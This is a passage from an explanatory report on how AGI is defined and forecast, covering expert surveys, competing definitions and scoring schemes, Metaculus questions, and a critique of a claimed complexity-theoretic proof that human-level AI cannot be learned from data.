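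Different people answered the two questions, so this doesn't show that individual researchers contradicted themselves. But Grace and colleagues assigned the wordings to respondents at random, so it is unlikely that one group simply happened to be more pessimistic. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the same kind of gap in the 2016 round, when respondents put the date for an even chance of full automation 122 years away, much later than their date for every task.

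Grace and colleagues don't know the cause. A preprint of the paper by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) offers several possibilities:

- Only the task question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption.
- The occupation question followed others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and respondents also had to think of a job that would be among the last to go. Working through hard cases may have made them more cautious.
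- Respondents may have thought of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task".
- They may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instruction not to.

The preprint contains some evidence against the explanation about physical work. When respondents named a job that would be among the last to be automated, the largest group of answers (91) fell under computing and mathematics, and the next largest under science.

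The form of the answer also mattered. Half the respondents gave the year by which a milestone would have a given probability, and the other half gave its probability by a given year. For the milestone covering every task, the 50% date was 17 years away in the first format and 34 in the second. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examines the raw answers. Among respondents who gave years, the median for a 50% chance was 20 years for every task and 70 for every occupation. Among those who gave probabilities, the median chance within 20 years was 30% for every task and 2% for every occupation. A few very large answers raised the mean for occupations to 784,000 years.

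Adamczewski also found that writers had reported the task date far more widely than the occupation date, so most readers saw only the earlier one. Adamczewski proposes combining the answers to both questions, which gives a 50% chance by 2073. This prevents people from picking the date they like, but it averages two inconsistent answers without explaining why they differ.

Katja Grace wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 that the group had run another round of its survey in 2024 and that results were coming soon. The results had not appeared on the AI Impacts blog by May 2026, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still treats the 2023 round as the latest large survey of experts.

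### Most economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter has a less demanding definition of AGI: highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Machines could meet this definition even if one trade couldn't be automated. But the charter doesn't specify how to measure "most". If machines outperformed people at 60% of the tasks in an economy, and those tasks earned 40% of its wages, they would meet the definition by number of tasks but not by wages.

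The value of work also changes once machines can do it. Companies used to employ rooms full of people to do arithmetic that computers now do for almost nothing. If forecasters count only work that people are still paid to do, machines could keep improving for decades without being able to do "most" of it. Forecasters can avoid this by fixing the list of work in advance, for example by using the jobs that existed in 2018.

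Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, provide some of the measurements that such a definition needs. They collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers of AI output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, Mertens and colleagues expect success rates of 88% to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030. However, the sample includes only tasks that a language model could attempt, and the 2030 projection counts work of minimally sufficient quality as a success. A model could therefore succeed on every task in the sample without outperforming a good worker at any of them.

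AGI can be given an exact economic definition. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) cites a press report that OpenAI and Microsoft have treated AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Accountants could check whether a system had earned that much, but the threshold has little to do with general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that narrow technologies such as the iPhone also generate billions.

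### A profile of mental abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI without reference to the economy, as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They sort these into ten abilities using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists developed by giving people many different tests and grouping the tests on which the same people tended to do well. The theory places general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow ones below those. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) traces the ten abilities to a list of 16 broad ones, from which Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones.

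Each of the ten abilities contributes up to 10 points to an AGI score, and a score of 100 means AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues scored OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
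| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The tests resemble those that psychologists give to people. One reasoning task is to work out an unstated rule for sorting cards, using feedback on each attempt. To test long-term memory, an examiner might ask what a film shown last weekend was about. GPT-5 failed all the long-term memory tests because it didn't retain new information from one session to the next. Developers partly make up for this by putting long documents into the model's working memory, but Hendrycks and colleagues think this gives a false impression of generality, since the method is expensive and fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience.

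Systems with very different abilities can get the same total. A system at 50% on all ten abilities gets 10 × 5 = 50 points, and a system at 100% on five and 0% on the other five gets 5 × 10 = 50. The first is mediocre at everything, while the second might reason and calculate perfectly but be unable to see, hear or remember anything. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that the total "could be misleading", because a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile.

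A forecaster who ignored the warning could go badly wrong. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4 and scored 30 points more. At that rate, the remaining 43 points would take about three and a half years, which would put AGI in early 2029. But 10 of those points are for storing long-term memories, where neither model scored anything, so the past gain doesn't show how quickly that ability will improve. In mathematics, GPT-5 already had full marks, so the open problems that AI solved in 2026 couldn't add any points.

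The equal weights are also a choice. If long-term storage counted for 20% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score about 51. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that can't retain anything between sessions should be called generally intelligent, however well it does on speed. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes replacing the plain average with a score that accounts for how evenly a system performs. A simple example is the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten results. It gives 50% to the evenly mediocre system and 0% to the one with five gaps. But GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score zero, which would hide the improvement between them.

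These objections concern scores below 100%. The choice of average makes no difference at the threshold, because an overall score of 100% requires 100% on every ability. The definition has other weaknesses as a target for forecasts. It specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect different people to grade the same system differently. They prefer this to a fixed test, which developers could train for, but two graders might date the arrival of AGI differently. They also explain that 100% represents mastery of everything tested, which a college degree doesn't guarantee. Many people who clearly have general intelligence would therefore fall short.

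Another difficulty is construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability it is said to measure. When a person recalls a list of words after a delay, psychologists can infer something about that person's memory in general, because they have studied how results on different memory tests correlate in people. They can't assume that these results correlate in the same way in a language model.

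### Which people to compare with

In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris, Shane Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed levels of AGI, which rate a system by the share of skilled adults it outperforms across a wide range of non-physical tasks. An "emerging" AGI equals or slightly exceeds an unskilled person, a "competent" one reaches the median skilled adult, and an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile. They placed ChatGPT and its rivals of the time at the emerging level. The scheme separated how well a system performs from the range of tasks it can do, but it didn't include a set of tests.

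In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), who again include Morris and Legg, set out how to build those tests. They list ten abilities: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking), executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. Researchers would test AI systems on tasks for each ability, give the same tasks to a demographically representative sample of people, and then see where each system falls within the range of human results. In March 2026, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public competition to create the missing evaluations, in *Measuring progress toward AGI*. The framework is a plan for measuring AI systems, so it gives forecasters no series of past scores to extrapolate.

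Its human samples would show how many people would get 57 points, which Hendrycks and colleagues' table doesn't. But the result depends on who is in the sample. A system might draft contracts better than 95% of the public but worse than nearly every lawyer. The 2023 levels compare AI with skilled adults, Hendrycks and colleagues compare it with a well-educated adult, and the LEAP panel compared it with the top tenth of experts, so a system could meet one standard years before another.

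### Whether AGI has already arrived

Four scholars at the University of California, San Diego, argue in a Nature comment that today's AI systems are generally intelligent by any reasonable standard, provided that people compare them fairly and don't favour human ways of thinking (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*). They reason that a person who can't draw or speak Chinese still has general intelligence, so it would be unfair to demand that a machine have no gaps.

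Chen and colleagues cite as evidence a March 2025 experiment in which judges held text conversations with people and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The judges took the model for a human 73% of the time, more often than they took the real people for human. Chen and colleagues add that language models have reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, helped mathematicians prove theorems, and produced scientific hypotheses that experiments then confirmed.

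The main strength of this evidence is its range, which no chess program could have matched. The conversation test is weaker than it sounds because each conversation lasted only about five minutes, which is long enough to show fluency but too short to show whether the model would remember the judge a week later.

Critics have attacked both the conclusion and the question. *Turing cycles* (2026), a philosopher's reply, disputes some details but objects more to the question, and notes that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "Artificial General Intelligence". The slip matters for timelines because forecasters usually expect AGI to do much more than general intelligence in the ordinary sense requires. Nearly all people have general intelligence in this sense, including many who couldn't hold down a skilled job, and a system may have it without being able to replace most workers.

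Another objection is that relying on behavioural evidence means treating people and language models as comparable black boxes. Engineers built the models and know that training optimises them to predict text, whereas nobody fully understands how the human mind works. This difference is relevant to whether "intelligence" is the right word for what the models have. It matters less to a forecaster who has defined AGI by the work a machine can do, because such a machine would affect employers whatever went on inside it.

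The strongest public models in December 2026 are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. Whether they count as AGI depends on the definition.

| Definition of AGI | Verdict in December 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | Not met | No machine can do all physical work, such as wiring a house |
| Every occupation | Not met | The same gap rules out electricians, surgeons and many others |
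| Most economically valuable work | Not met for the whole economy, disputed for work at a computer | Depends on how one measures "most" and whether physical work counts |
| $100 billion in profit | Not met | No developer has earned this from its models |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' profile | Not shown | Requires 100 points, and the published scores stop at GPT-5's 57 |
| "Competent" level of 2023 | Disputed | Strong results in many fields, but weak evidence of lasting learning |
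| General intelligence as Chen and colleagues use it | Met | Broad competence is enough, and gaps are allowed |

People can agree about what these models do and still disagree about whether AGI exists. Hendrycks and colleagues published their score of 57 four months before Chen and colleagues declared that human-level intelligence had arrived, and both groups were writing about much the same generation of models. Chen and colleagues counted what the models can do, while Hendrycks and colleagues also counted the abilities the models lack.

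### Dropping the term or replacing it

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) conclude that researchers should stop organising their field around AGI. They list six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. These include bad science, presenting the choice of goals as value-neutral, and an illusion of consensus, in which people who use the same word assume they share a goal. They want researchers to set specific goals, accept that several different ones are worth pursuing, and include more disciplines and communities in choosing them.

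The 2023 survey supports their point about consensus. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much they disagreed with a typical colleague about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, only 10% answered "a lot", although individual forecasts varied widely. But Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are concerned with what researchers should aim for, and people may need to forecast a technology even if nobody should pursue it. A government, for example, still has to plan for machines that could replace many workers, even if it thinks building them is a bad goal.

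Forecasters can reply with an operational definition, in the form of a question that has exact resolution rules, meaning a written statement of what would count as a yes. Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, posted such a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, where some 1,800 people have since made predictions. *When will the first general AI system be devised* requires a single unified software system that can do all of the following:

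- reliably pass a two-hour conversation test, with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask difficult questions in order to expose it;
- answer exam questions across many academic subjects to a high standard;
- solve programming problems of the kind employers set in job interviews;
- control a robot well enough to assemble a complicated model car from written instructions.

Because the system must be "unified", nobody can claim success with four separate programs. Judging whether a system passes "reliably" still takes some judgement, but these rules are far less open to dispute than "human-level intelligence". People who disagree about whether the first system to qualify is AGI can still agree on the day it qualified.

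Because the question's rules stay the same, changes in the forecast are informative. The Metaculus median was April 2030 in February 2025, October 2033 in October 2025, and November 2030 in July 2026. New participants may explain part of this movement. On the same day in July, forecasters expected a "weakly general" system, which Metaculus defines in a separate question, by September 2027. Anyone who quotes "the Metaculus date for AGI" therefore needs to say which question it answers.

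A question with exact rules can still miss what people care about. In a small play-money market on Manifold, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders put a 76% chance on the first system that satisfies Barnett's rules being too limited to deserve the name AGI. The market's creator will settle it by personal judgement, which brings back the vagueness that the rules were meant to remove. The rules could also be too strict, because a system that ran companies and made scientific discoveries wouldn't qualify if it couldn't assemble the model car.

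Barnett's question resolves only when one system meets every requirement, so its date may depend mostly on progress in robotics. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' demand for specific goals suggests that forecasters could instead ask about each ability separately, without labelling the set. A labour ministry worried about office jobs would learn more from a forecast of when AI can do a given list of those jobs at a stated quality and cost.

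## The claimed proof that human-level AI cannot be learned from data

A sceptic who thinks that AGI is far away needs evidence of a specific obstacle, and van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved that one exists. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, they accept that thinking is a form of computation and that a program that behaves like a person could exist, but argue that nobody could find it by learning from data in any realistic amount of time. They conclude that any system built "within the next few decades or so" is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind.

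### An engineer with perfect data

The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has far better conditions than any real laboratory. The engineer's examples of human behaviour contain no errors or bias. Dr Ingenia can use any training method, including those not yet invented, and a suitable program is guaranteed to exist. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if the task is intractable even then, it must be at least as hard in practice.

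Intractable problems are solvable in principle, but by no method whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the input. The size here is *n*, the number of bits needed to describe a situation. The other parts of the problem are:

- *s*, a situation, written as a string of *n* bits;
- *B*, the set of all possible behaviours, also written as strings of bits;
- *B*ₛ, the behaviours that a person might show in situation *s*;
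- *D*, the distribution from which the engineer draws examples, each of which pairs a situation with a behaviour;
- *K*, the greatest length that the finished program may have.

The engineer must find a program *A*, no longer than *K*, for which

Pr[*A*(*s*) is in *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + *ε*(*n*).

The fraction is the success rate of someone who picks behaviours at random. If there are 256 possible behaviours and a person might show 16 of them, it is 6.25%. The program has to beat this by *ε*(*n*), which can be tiny, provided it doesn't shrink faster than 1/*n*ᵈ for some fixed *d*. With *d* = 2 and situations of 1,000 bits, the required margin is one in a million, so a success rate of 6.2501% would be enough. Training may also fail nearly every time, provided its chance of success, *δ*(*n*), stays above a lower limit of the same form.

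A system could meet this standard and still behave bizarrely in almost every situation. Such a low standard makes the theorem look very strong, because much closer imitation should be even harder.

### The proof by contradiction

Van Rooij and colleagues connect the engineer's task to a more abstract problem, which they call Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives examples that each consist of a string of *n* bits and a label, 0 or 1, together with a limit *k* on the length of programs. The solver also knows that one of two cases holds:

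- **Perfect:** some efficient program of at most *k* bits predicts every label correctly.
- **Chance:** no program of at most *k* bits, however slow, predicts the labels noticeably better than a coin toss. Its advantage is at most 1/2^(*n*^(1−*c*)), where *c* is a constant between 0 and 1. For *n* = 1,000 and *c* = 0.1, that is about 1 in 10¹⁵¹.

The solver has to decide which case it is. Hirahara proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022) that telling such cases apart is NP-hard, even though they are almost as different as they could be. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

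The proof then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that some training method solves Dr Ingenia's task in polynomial time.
2. Take any example of Perfect-vs-Chance and give its data to the training method, with the strings as situations, the labels as behaviours and *K* equal to *k*.
3. Test the resulting program on fresh data. Repeat the training and testing many times, and keep the best program.
4. Answer "perfect" if that program clearly beats chance, and "chance" if it doesn't.

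In the perfect case a good program exists, so each training run has some small probability of finding one that beats chance, and enough runs make success almost certain. If that probability and the margin over chance are both one in a million, the solver needs a few million runs and trillions of test examples for each, but these large numbers grow only polynomially with *n*. In the chance case no program of the permitted length can pass the test. The training method would therefore solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, which contradicts the belief that nobody can.

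The contradiction depends on the assumption that no randomised polynomial-time algorithm solves every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. Computer scientists write this as NP ⊄ BPP. The assumption has to cover randomised algorithms because the solver in the proof relies on random samples and may occasionally give a wrong answer, and Hirahara's result also uses randomised methods. It is at least as strong as the more famous conjecture P ≠ NP. Most experts believe both, but nobody has proved either, so the Ingenia theorem is conditional.

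### Existing systems as "decoys"

Because developers built today's systems in a realistic amount of time, van Rooij and colleagues infer that these systems must have failed at the engineer's task. They call them "decoys", meaning systems that seem human in casual use but behave quite differently under careful testing. They also rule out building a mind in parts. If engineers could efficiently model language, reasoning and perception separately and then efficiently join them, they would have an efficient method for the whole, which the theorem excludes.

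The paper says that AI systems will remain wrong in "exponentially many situations", however much they improve. This is a weaker criticism than it sounds. If each situation is described by 1,000 bits, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible situations, and a system that handled 99.9% of them correctly would still fail in about 2⁹⁹⁰.

The claim that existing systems miss even the theorem's low standard is harder to defend. Almost no random string of characters is a sensible answer to a question, so a language model that answers sensibly even occasionally does much better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues could correctly reply that the theorem concerns what happens as situations become more and more complex, so success at one level of complexity doesn't contradict it. But then only tests, not the theorem, can show that today's systems are decoys in the situations people put to them.

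### The missing distribution

The main objection to the proof comes from Guerzhoy (2024), who argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that van Rooij and colleagues use *D* with two different meanings. *D* is the distribution of human behaviour when they describe the engineer's task, but in the proof it is any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently.

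The change of meaning occurs in step 2. Suppose a training method learns human behaviour very well but fails on the strings and labels of Perfect-vs-Chance. It would fully meet Dr Ingenia's goal without solving the NP-hard problem, so there would be no contradiction.

The proof does work if the engineer's method has to succeed on every distribution that a computer can sample. But then, as Guerzhoy points out, the theorem shows only that some efficiently computable functions can't be learned efficiently, which computer scientists have known since Leslie Valiant's 1984 work on learning. Cryptographic hash functions, for example, are easy to compute but designed so that nobody can find a usable pattern in their output. Human behaviour, by contrast, has a great deal of structure. A person's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and what people see has the regularities of natural images.

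Guerzhoy illustrates the mistake with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The proof uses no fact about people, so one can replace "situation" with "photograph" and "behaviour" with "label". The argument would then prove that learning to classify ImageNet is intractable, although a neural network learned to do it well in 2012. It would also prove that no machine can learn to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is a trivial task.

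Guerzhoy compares the reasoning to a mistake about satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. SAT is NP-hard, but many formulas are easy. For example, a computer can quickly solve even a long formula if it consists of conditions that each involve at most two variables. It is therefore a mistake to conclude that a particular formula is hard because SAT is. The Ingenia theorem is also a worst-case result. It concerns the hardest distributions, and human behaviour may not be one of them.

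This also undermines the claim that, because the engineer is given perfect data, the real task must be at least as hard as the engineer's. Van Rooij and colleagues made the engineer's task easier by removing errors from the data, but harder by requiring success on every distribution.

### The limit on program length

The size limit *K* creates a second gap between the theorem and practice. In the perfect cases that Hirahara constructed, a simple rule sets the label to 1 if an odd number of certain positions in the string contain a 1. One can find such a rule from a moderate number of examples by Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous equations. Hirahara explains that the hard part is deciding whether a very short program can express the rule.

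A program that lists the chosen positions needs about *n* bits, plus a small fixed amount of code. If *K* is at least that large, these cases of Perfect-vs-Chance are easy, because the solver can find the best rule by elimination and test it on fresh data. They can be hard only if *K* is smaller, which means the program must be shorter than roughly the length of one situation.

Engineers don't work under such a limit. A model with 100 billion numbers of 16 bits each occupies 1.6 trillion bits, while a million characters of text take about 8 million. Van Rooij and colleagues allow Dr Ingenia to buy more memory, but the theorem requires a training method that works for every *K*, including values far too small for any practical purpose. Other proofs show that some functions are hard to learn even without a tight size limit, but they need stronger assumptions, such as the security of certain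 codes, and they also concern functions chosen to be hard.

### Three obstacles to a repair

Guerzhoy doesn't claim that a correct proof is impossible, but identifies three obstacles to one.

**Defining human behaviour.** A theorem about the distribution of human behaviour requires a mathematical description of that distribution. Van Rooij and colleagues emphasise that people can respond to new situations of almost any kind, which might suggest that the distribution is close to arbitrary. Guerzhoy replies that a proof of this would be very interesting, but their paper doesn't contain one. Limiting *D* to distributions that a computer can sample doesn't help much, because these still include distributions in which people constantly utter ungrammatical nonsense.

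People can follow algorithms, so one might look for hard-to-learn human behaviour in a person who is as unpredictable as a cryptographic function. But working memory is small, and people usually carry out long calculations on paper. Learning may become much easier if the training data include the written steps, and the task may become unnatural if they don't. For example, no learner could predict a message encrypted with a secret random key, but this failure would not measure the learner's intelligence. People may also follow only algorithms that resemble known ones, and the training data may already contain code for those.

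An inductive bias is a learning method's tendency to favour some patterns over others. The no-free-lunch theorem rules out a bias that suits every problem, but a bias can suit a particular kind of data. Convolutional networks, for instance, learn easily from photographs because their design matches the structure of images. A proof that human behaviour cannot be learned from data would probably have to show that no feasible method has a suitable bias for it.

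Guerzhoy's paper has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the theorem. In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), van Rooij restated the result for psychologists and warned them against treating AI systems as minds or using them in place of human participants. The article repeats that training machines to human-level cognition is intractable, and adds that the Sun will die before anyone creates AGI this way. It doesn't address the objection about the distribution, and there seems to be no direct published reply to Guerzhoy. The warning to psychologists doesn't depend on the theorem, since a model can predict what people do without working the way they do.

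### How long an intractable problem takes

The comparison with the Sun's lifetime requires an estimate of the running time, which the theorem doesn't provide. If the theorem's assumption holds, NP-hardness rules out polynomial running times, but superpolynomial running times vary widely.

| Running time | Steps for *n* = 100 | Steps for *n* = 1,000 | Polynomial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *n*³ | 10⁶ | 10⁹ | Yes |
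| *n*^(log₂ *n*) | 2 × 10¹³ | 10³⁰ | No |
| 2^(*n*^0.9) | 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁵¹ | No |
| 2ⁿ | 10³⁰ | 10³⁰¹ | No |

A problem that takes *n*^(log₂ *n*) steps is intractable by definition, yet an ordinary computer could solve it for *n* = 100 within a few hours. Researchers needed a further assumption to conclude that an NP-hard problem takes exponential time, and for about 25 years they usually chose the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH).

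Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed ETH in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which each condition involves at most three variables, such as "*x* is true or *y* is true or *z* is false". For a formula with *n* variables, the obvious method is to try all 2ⁿ combinations of true and false. Cleverer methods had reduced the time to 2^(*εn*) for various values of *ε* below 1. ETH is the conjecture that no method can reduce *ε* below some fixed positive value.

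AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. As Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, explain, the new algorithms solve 3-SAT in time

2^(*O*(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*)),

where *O* hides a constant factor. As *n* grows, the exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of *n*, so it eventually falls below *εn* for every positive *ε*. In November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an elementary refutation, which *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) cites alongside the two original ones.

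The refutation doesn't affect the Ingenia theorem, because the new algorithms don't run in polynomial time and so don't contradict P ≠ NP or NP ⊄ BPP. It does remove the usual basis for inferring exponential running time from NP-hardness. Brunner and colleagues propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward in 1990. Stated for 3-SAT, the hypothesis is that no algorithm runs in time 2^(*n*^(1−*ε*)) for any positive *ε*. The new algorithms are consistent with this, since for large *n*, dividing *n* by √log *n* reduces it far less than raising it to a power such as 0.9 does. Brunner and colleagues show that many results based on ETH still hold under the older hypothesis, with a tiny loss in the exponent. They also extend their method to randomised algorithms, as the Ingenia proof would require.

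Even an exponential lower bound for 3-SAT wouldn't directly give one for learning. To show that a problem is NP-hard, researchers typically convert formulas into instances of that problem, and the instances are often much longer than the formulas. Suppose a formula of size *s* becomes an instance of size *s*². An instance of size 1,000 then encodes a formula of size about 32, and a computer can try 2³² combinations in seconds or minutes. To estimate how long Dr Ingenia would need, a sceptic must work out how much Hirahara's construction increases the size, which could matter far more than the difference between ETH and its replacement.

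The new algorithms also have no practical use. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated how large a formula must be before the proved running time beats the best older methods. For general 3-SAT, Majdoddin's improvements lowered the estimate from about 2^(2.2 × 10¹²) variables to 2^(8.6 × 10⁹). Anthropic's algorithm belongs to a class that Majdoddin calls grid algorithms, none of which can gain anything below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. The observable universe contains roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms, so any formula that someone could write down is as hard to solve in practice as it was before October.

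A theorem about growth can thus be correct and yet irrelevant to problems of realistic size. This applies to the Ingenia theorem too. People deal with situations of limited complexity, and a proof that learning becomes infeasible as *n* increases without limit doesn't show that it is infeasible at the sizes that matter to them.

### Other arguments for impossibility

Sceptics have offered many other reasons why language models can't reach human level. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts them into five types by the alleged limitation.

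| Type | Claim about human-level language | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computability | No computer program can produce it | Roger Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem |
| Complexity | A program could, but would take far too long | Jerry Fodor's argument from the frame problem |
| Learnability | An efficient program exists, but language models can't learn it from a feasible amount of data | The Ingenia theorem |
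| Representation | Language models can't contain such a program | The comparison of language models to "stochastic parrots" |
| Category error | Producing it isn't a matter of computation at all | The claim that text alone can never lead to meaning |

Many of the arguments are about learnability, including some that seem to point to a deeper limitation. Yann LeCun, for example, has argued that language models lack a model of the world. Large neural networks can in principle represent a very wide range of mechanisms, so Guerzhoy thinks the real question is whether they can learn a world model from text.

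Experiments can refute claims that something cannot be learned from data. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller tried the prompt "Three plus five equals" on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. It failed, and they predicted that no system trained purely on text could solve the problem. GPT-3, released the same year, could do simple arithmetic. This shows the risk of inferring a permanent limit from one model's errors, though it doesn't show that every such prediction will fail.

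Penrose's argument is more ambitious, because it would rule out human-level intelligence in any ordinary computer, however it was built. It starts from Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem about sets of axioms and rules that a computer could apply. Given any such set that is consistent and strong enough for basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a true statement that can't be derived from it. Penrose argues that human mathematicians can see that the statement is true, so their understanding can't consist of following those rules. Since this holds for any such set of rules, he concludes that no computer program can reproduce human understanding.

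The argument's weak point is its assumption of consistency. Gödel's statement is true only if the rules never lead to a contradiction, and a mathematician who can't confirm this can't see that the statement is true. People have good reasons to believe that a small, familiar system of axioms is consistent, but they might have none for a program complex enough to imitate a mathematician. Mathematicians also make mistakes and sometimes hold contradictory beliefs, so whatever rules describe their thinking may not be consistent. Besides, a machine could do an accountant's job without recognising the truth of its own Gödel statement.

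Fodor's argument concerns the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which of one's beliefs new information affects. Solving it perfectly is intractable in general. But as Guerzhoy notes, nobody claims that people solve it perfectly, so a machine wouldn't have to do so to match them.

Guerzhoy also replies more generally to arguments from complexity. A physical process on Earth produced human beings. If producing organisms with human-level language were intractable, then either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. Guerzhoy finds it more reasonable to doubt that P ≠ NP than to believe that such an unlikely event occurred, and suggests that sceptics who assume P ≠ NP may be begging the question.

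The argument shows that physics allows human-level minds to arise without a designer. But it leaves out a possibility raised by Guerzhoy's own criticism of the Ingenia theorem, that the general problem may be intractable even though this particular case was manageable. If so, P ≠ NP could be true and evolution would not have needed luck. Evolution also had billions of years and an entire planet, and it didn't learn from recordings of human behaviour. So engineers could still need a very long time to find a human-level system, even though evolution succeeded.

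### Worst cases in mathematics

How much one can conclude from an argument about automating mathematics also depends on the distinction between worst cases and particular cases. Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, argue that settling open questions will remain inherently difficult despite advances in computing, including AI. They treat finding proofs as a single problem with infinitely many cases: given any mathematical statement, decide whether it follows from the accepted axioms. No algorithm can do this for every statement. If one asks only for proofs up to a certain length, the problem becomes solvable in principle but is still NP-hard.

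Dean and Naibo discuss three successes of automated methods that might seem to count against their view. In the 1990s a theorem prover settled the Robbins problem, a question about the axioms of Boolean algebra. In 2016 a SAT solver showed that however the positive whole numbers are coloured red and blue, some solution of *a*² + *b*² = *c*² is all one colour. A language model, combined with other techniques, later improved a lower bound for cap sets, which are collections of points with no three on a line. Dean and Naibo regard all three as brute-force search. They add that the results have low logical complexity, which roughly means that one can establish each by finding and checking a single finite object. They expect the same of automated results in the foreseeable future.

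The refutation of ETH doesn't fit this description, because it requires showing that an algorithm is both correct and fast on infinitely many formulas, not just exhibiting one object with a property that a computer can check. AI has also solved other well-known open problems in 2026. Dean and Naibo's expectation about AI's results has therefore failed, but their theorem-based premise that no algorithm can settle every mathematical statement remains true.

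That premise doesn't put AI at a disadvantage to people. Dean and Naibo themselves say that discovering proofs is hard for computers for essentially the same reason it is hard for humans. Mathematicians don't work on arbitrary statements but choose questions that connect to existing theory and seem within reach, and those may be much easier than the worst cases. A machine could therefore outperform every living mathematician on the questions mathematicians ask, even though it couldn't answer infinitely many others.

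### Neither impossible nor inevitable

Van Rooij and colleagues direct their theorem mainly at people who say that AGI is inevitable. They argue that anyone who makes this claim must have a tractable procedure for building it and a proof that the procedure works. They are right that nobody has such a proof, and Guerzhoy agrees, but its absence does not prove that no procedure could work. A proof either way would require a mathematical account of human-like behaviour, and psychologists are nowhere near having one.

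A forecaster could avoid this gap by choosing an operational definition, such as the four tests in Barnett's question on Metaculus. NP-hardness would then have little relevance, because it describes how difficulty grows with the size of a problem, and a fixed set of tests has a fixed size. The definition wouldn't help prove that AGI is inevitable either, since no theorem guarantees that training will produce a system that passes. Guerzhoy thinks that if a system with human-level language ever exists, people will see it demonstrated before anyone proves that it is possible. Forecasters who give only probabilities don't need such a proof, but they need evidence about how quickly the systems are improving.

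## What scaling laws predict and what they leave out

The best-tested quantitative rule in AI concerns how well a language model predicts text. At each point the model gives a probability to every possible next token, usually a short word or part of one. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that actually comes next, that token's surprisal is −log₂ *p* bits, which is 1 bit when *p* is 1/2 and 3 bits when *p* is 1/8. The loss is the average surprisal over a whole text. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains that the loss is also the number of bits per token needed to store the text after compressing it with the model's predictions.

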